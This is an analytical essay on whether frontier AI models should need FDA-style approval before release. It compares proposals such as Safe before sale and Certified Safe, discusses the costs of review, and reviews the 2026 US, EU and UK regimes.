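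The agency also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Healthcare Dive reports that in an earlier consultation on AI devices, patients called for stronger reporting after sale, while device companies preferred to keep to existing rules. The exchange only works if the monitoring happens. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. Lenz adds that the FDA's device centre has offered this exchange before but has been reluctant to make it.

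### A test of safety, or a duty to disclose?

Stein and Dunlop reply that a regulator learns by running the approval process and can set firm thresholds later. The history of drug regulation gives them some support. The AI Now Institute cites the argument of Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to its project, that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. On this view, producing knowledge is one of the FDA's main achievements, alongside the safety of particular products.

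Carpenter and Ezell also expect regulators to learn, but they are less sure that pre-market approval has to come first. The FDA could inspect drugs and remove them from the market for three decades before Congress let it block them before sale, and its standards improved along with pharmacology and statistics. An AI regulator might similarly learn a good deal from registration and incident reporting. They recognise that the most severe harms might be hard to recover from, and that a regulator using this approach would learn about them too late.

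*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a more detailed design, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. It would apply to any model whose planned training would use more than some large amount of computing power. Before training could begin, the regulator would have to see a timetable and a forecast of the model's abilities, verify the security measures, and authorise the training run. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements for release, called the certification basis, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. A successful model would receive a "deployment card" stating the conditions under which the developer could release it.

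This improves on *Safe before sale* because everyone could see what an approval meant. But someone still has to write the list of requirements, which *Certified Safe* counts among its five major challenges, along with designing experiments that reliably show whether a model meets each one. Another is the computing threshold, which may cover safe models.

Until regulators have such a list, the approval gate is mostly a duty to disclose, backed by the power to delay release. This is still more useful than an ordinary reporting rule, because the regulator can insist on tests that the company would rather skip. But approval would mean only that the regulator had found no reason to refuse. The public might well think it meant the model was safe, so the regulator would need to publish what it had and had not tested for.

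FDA-style approval could become a real test of safety for one danger at a time. Experts might agree fairly soon on how much help with a particular kind of cyberattack is too much, and on an experiment to measure that help. They are much less likely to agree on a pass mark for a model's effect on education or politics.

### Approving each model by its likeness to the last

Once a regulator has approved some models, it will be tempted to judge new ones by comparing them with those. The FDA does this under the 510(k) route, which nearly all authorised AI devices have taken. Each new device only has to resemble an earlier one, called the predicate, so differences can build up over successive approvals. This is known as "predicate creep".

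Suppose a program recognises 95 of every 100 medical emergencies, and the regulator accepts a new version as equivalent if it misses no more than one extra case in 100 than the version before. After ten new versions, the program could be recognising only 85, even though each version passed its comparison. A series of small approvals can therefore lead to a product that the regulator would have rejected at the start.

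Foundation models would be especially prone to this because developers update them often. Carpenter and Ezell note that a new model with much the same design and data as an existing one might not count as new for regulatory purposes. A model could also drift by improving, rather than by getting worse as in the example. If it gets slightly better at writing code with each version, it also gets slightly better at writing malicious code, so it could become more dangerous.

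A regulator could prevent much of this by comparing every version with the same fixed reference. It could also make every version meet the same minimum standard, but regulators do not yet have a settled standard. We may soon learn from generative medical devices how serious the problem is. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants existing law to keep governing which devices can serve as predicates, the authorised devices with which new ones are compared. Once the FDA authorises the first device of a kind, others could then be authorised by comparison with it, as later blood-drawing robots can be with the Aletta.

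### Harm before sale, and recall after it

A drug that fails in development is usually shelved and poses little danger. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with an AI model, which thieves can copy and use even if the developer never releases it. An approval requirement that applies only at the point of sale does not cover that risk or use by the developer's own staff.

*Certified Safe* lists unapproved deployment, including internal use by the developer, as the first of its challenges, and recommends regulation from early development onwards. Its proposed authorisation before training would help, but the regulator could judge only the developer's forecasts and precautions, because the model wouldn't exist yet. Evidence about the model would start to become available during training, if the developer measured its abilities at regular checkpoints.

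This kind of oversight looks more like supervising a bank than approving a drug. The regulator would need to know what the company was doing from month to month, which takes a lot of people. According to Carpenter and Ezell, US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, although they had far more institutions to watch than an AI regulator would.

The AI Now Institute finds that the FDA's ability to act drops significantly once a product is on the market, and that its record of acting successfully gets worse too. A physical product can still be tracked down, though. To recall Elixir Sulfanilamide in 1937, the FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to find the 633 crates the manufacturer had shipped. *Certified Safe* recounts that they recovered the 234 gallons patients had not yet used.

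No number of inspectors could do the same for a model whose weights are public. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune the model and share the result under another name.

The FDA is considering accepting weaker evidence for medical devices in return for closer monitoring. That wouldn't work for models with published weights, because nobody can withdraw them. A regulator that wanted to see a model in real use before deciding could require the developer to offer it through its own servers first, and only then allow the weights to be published.

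## What would approval cost, and how far have governments gone?

If a model is held back, people go without any benefits it would have brought. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a 2026 article opposing pre-approval, gives the example of beta blockers, which treat heart disease and high blood pressure. By its account, the FDA approved the first of these drugs, propranolol, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. The agency didn't approve it for high blood pressure and angina, a chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart, until 1978. The article reports that experts, whom it doesn't name, estimate that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year.

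These figures should be read with caution. Thousands of deaths a year would add up to tens of thousands in a decade, which is also the article's estimate for all FDA delays, so beta blockers would account for a large part of the total. And once the FDA had approved propranolol for one use, doctors could prescribe it for others, so the wait until 1978 slowed those uses but did not prevent them. The number of deaths depends on how many patients went untreated as a result, which can't be worked out from the approval dates. Still, delaying an effective drug can kill people, and the public is more likely to blame officials for approving a harmful drug than for the deaths of patients waiting for a good one.

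The article also contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a typical drug with the 10 to 15 months in which AI models "come and go". But those years cover all the research and trials from the drug's discovery onward. A better comparison is the median of 349 days for AI devices in the FDA's pre-market approval process. Even that would use up most of a model's time on the market, so an AI regulator would have to work much faster than the FDA.

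### When is a delay worth it?

Review is worthwhile if the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds what it costs:

*p* × *q* × *H* > *B* + *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the model would cause serious harm if released without review, *q* is the chance that review would prevent that harm, and *H* is the size of the harm. *B* is the benefit lost to delay, and *C* is the cost of compliance.

Suppose, using invented figures, that serious harm would cost $100 billion, review has a 25 per cent chance of preventing it, each day of delay costs society $10 million, and compliance costs $50 million. A 30-day review would then cost $350 million in total and be worthwhile if the chance of serious harm were above 1.4 per cent. That threshold rises to 3.8 per cent for a 90-day review and about 14 per cent for a 349-day review. If review had only a 5 per cent chance of preventing the harm, the threshold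 for a 30-day review would be 7 per cent.

A government can limit the delay, and companies can estimate their compliance costs, but nobody has reliable figures for *p*, *q* or *H*. The benefit lost is also hard to estimate, because it depends on how much better the new model is than the ones people already have. Much of the disagreement over approval is about *p* and *q*, and the doubts about whether anyone can test a foundation model properly concern *q*.

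Delay can also add to the danger, because a model that finds flaws in software helps attackers but also the people who repair those flaws. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* accepts that cybersecurity defenders might reasonably get early access, which would preserve some of the benefit while everyone else waited for approval.

### Could small companies afford approval?

Stein and Dunlop acknowledge that high compliance costs are a weakness of the FDA's system. A multi-stage clinical trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, and they warn that such costs can lead to monopolies, high prices and a focus on the most profitable products. Large companies can also survive a delayed launch more easily than a start-up or a university laboratory.

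Data on European medicines are consistent with this. Of 139 new medicines authorised between 2013 and 2015, small and medium-sized companies originated 20 per cent but held the marketing authorisation for only 14 per cent (Enes, 2020, *Key achievements of the EMA's SME regulation*). Large companies originated 22 per cent and held the authorisation for 53 per cent. The cost of approval is probably one reason, though selling a medicine across Europe would be expensive even without it.

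For the largest AI models, approval would probably cost little compared with training. The burden would be heavier for a small company that adapts someone else's model, especially if each new version needed its own approval.

Stein and Dunlop suggest lighter requirements for small companies with few users, help with compliance, and faster approval for clearly beneficial products, such as models for scientific discovery. They cite the European Medicines Agency, which has an office that offers smaller companies advice and reduced fees. They say this helped raise these companies' approval rate from 40 per cent in 2016 to 89 per cent in 2020.

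The percentages are correct and match those in EMA's *Success rate for marketing authorisation applications from SMEs doubles* (2021). But the 2016 figure represents four successes in ten applications, and the office opened in 2005, so both figures date from after the help began. According to Enes's figures, most of the change came from fewer withdrawals. Five of the ten applicants withdrew in 2016, compared with one of 15 in the first 11 months of 2020. Companies may have prepared better applications, perhaps with the office's help, or weaker candidates may have stopped applying.

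The rate then fell to 42 per cent in 2022, according to EMA's *2022 SME office annual report*, and recovered to 75 per cent in EMA's *2023 SME office annual report*. It was 64 per cent for 2021 to 2025 as a whole (EMA, 2026). The figures show that small companies can often get through a strict process when help is available, but not how much the help contributed or how many companies never applied because of the cost.

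Lighter rules for small companies carry their own risk, because a company with few users can still publish a dangerous model's weights. A fast approval route for scientific models could also let through some of the most dangerous ones, since a model that is good at biology may be useful for making weapons.

### Is approval a restraint on speech?

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* also argues that requiring approval for systems that generate speech looks like an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before publication. The First Amendment to the US Constitution makes such bans very hard to justify. But the article claims only that AI has "some" constitutional protection, and it does not analyze how a court would rule.

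How easily a regulator could legally defend refusing a model would probably depend on its reasons. Refusing a model because it can break into computer systems has little to do with the opinions it expresses, so that would be much easier to defend than refusing one because of its answers about politics or race. Stein and Dunlop's proposal is open to legal challenge because it covers bias as well as security. They even suggest that it might be necessary to "prohibit or discourage" users from prompting a model for output that reinforces racial stereotypes. A narrower approval requirement would be safer legally, but it would leave out many of the harms that concern them.

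### A voluntary review in the United States

On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested that developers might have to prove advanced models safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, soon played this down and promised to empower innovators, "not bureaucracy".

Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) notes that Hassett's idea echoed a proposal by Mike Posner of New York University, for whom the article's author works, but does not mention Stein and Dunlop. Comparisons with the FDA were common before Stein and Dunlop wrote, so the similarity between their proposal and Hassett's idea is not evidence that they influenced US policy. Their documented influence is on other researchers. For example, the AI Now Institute's *The Food and Drug Administration* refers readers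 to them for an account of the FDA's device process.

A draft executive order would have given the government 90 days to review a model. President Trump withdrew it in May, hours before the signing ceremony, over concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China. The version he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, directs agencies to develop classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The 30 days cover only the period before this limited release, so the public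 may wait longer.

The order covers only cyber capabilities, and it states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model. As written, testing before release is almost all it has in common with FDA approval.

#### The restrictions on Anthropic

The government soon showed that it could stop a release by other means. According to *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (Londoño, 2026), when Anthropic decided to widen access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from using them. Anthropic said it could find no practical way to enforce the ban and shut the models down. Fable returned weeks later, after private negotiations, with new safeguards that limited what it could do. OpenAI also delayed a model, reportedly at the White House's request.

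Londoño, who writes for the Cato Institute, concludes that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The Anthropic case is weak evidence for this because, by Londoño's own account, Anthropic said it had tested the model with government officials, who had assured it the model was safe. The case suggests that cooperating with the review did little to protect a company from a later ban.

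The export controls worked much like a recall, and they were effective because Anthropic ran the models on its own servers. Stein and Dunlop want regulators to have this kind of power, but with standard criteria for using it. According to Londoño, the government relied on verbal evidence in this case and produced no report of an expert evaluation.

#### An unpublished framework

The administration finished the detailed rules for voluntary review in August but had not published them by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in early August that the administration planned to exempt lower-cost open models (*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026). The exemption would spare many small developers the cost of review, but open models are also the hardest to withdraw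 after release.

Secrecy may also favour large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that big companies had read the rules while open-source developers had largely been left out, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the rules published. There is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train their models to pass, but it doesn't apply to the rules on which models need testing and what happens afterwards.

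By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) was calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. It was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Should review be compulsory?

*Just Security* argues that the order should have made review compulsory, because a voluntary system cannot bind a developer that is reckless, controlled by a hostile government, or changes its mind. It accepts that many harms are hard to test for, but argues that cybersecurity is different because a model either can or cannot find and exploit a software flaw.

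This is a good reason to start with cybersecurity, though the test can miss a capability. A success shows that the model can carry out an attack, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave it the wrong tools or instructions. Someone also has to decide how much capability is too much, given that defenders want it too. A US law could not stop a foreign developer from publishing a model's weights abroad.

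Londoño opposes FDA-style approval because it could lead to regulatory capture and let officials punish companies they dislike, but thinks the White House's informal system may be worse. A formal regulator would have to make decisions on technical grounds, publish its reasons and allow appeals, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private. Londoño also accuses the FDA of imposing extra reviews for political reasons. Legal procedure evidently doesn't protect companies completely, but they can challenge a decision far more easily when the reasons are published.

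Both articles therefore support clear criteria tied to specific risks, but they disagree about whether a developer should need permission. Londoño wants Congress to pass a law that applies only to significant risks and limits what officials can do.

Congress has considered going further than the order. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted a power to block unsafe models, a legal duty of care for AI companies, and federal rules that would override state AI laws. The power to block releases is the main part of Stein and Dunlop's gate that the order lacks.

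A stricter proposal than *Safe before sale* drew attention after the Democrats won the midterm elections in November. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes the Ban Superintelligence Act, backed by Bernie Sanders, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Greg Casar. Developers would need a permit from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work on "advanced" AI, as defined by the department's secretary, and would have to give the department complete access to their computer systems and premises. *Safe before sale* would require only notice before a large training run. The bill would also cover a model that a company used internally and never sold. In November it was unclear whether moderate Democrats would support it.

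### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union has binding rules for foundation models but does not generally require developers to get approval before releasing them. Since August 2025, its AI Act, adopted in 2024, has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, but does not need permission to release it.

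From August 2026, the Act lets the Commission demand information, evaluate a model itself, and ask a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Developers that fail to comply can be fined up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. These powers resemble the monitoring and recall that *Safe before sale* proposes. But a European developer can start earning money from a model before the regulator has judged the evidence, so it has less reason to help the regulator understand the model quickly.

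The United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023 and renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, tested models through voluntary agreements with companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in 2024 that the testers needed legal powers to obtain access and that there had to be a way to block unsafe releases. The Labour government elected that year had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

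| Regime | Who must submit a model? | What evidence? | Who may refuse release? | What follows release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe before sale* | Foundation model developers, possibly in tiers | Company tests and independent audits | The regulator | Incident reports, inspections and recall |
| US order, June 2026 | Nobody | Classified cyber tests, if the developer takes part | Nobody under the order | No monitoring duties for developers |
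| EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024 | No submission for approval, but developers of the largest models must notify the Commission | Documentation, and risk evaluations for the largest models | Nobody before release | Incident reports for the largest models, fines and possible withdrawal |
| UK testing, 2024 | Nobody | Tests agreed with the developer | Nobody | No special regime for foundation models |

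The EU is closest to Stein and Dunlop's proposal on evidence and monitoring. In 2026, the United States came closer than the EU to refusing a model, but it used export controls, after a voluntary review that gave it no power to refuse one.
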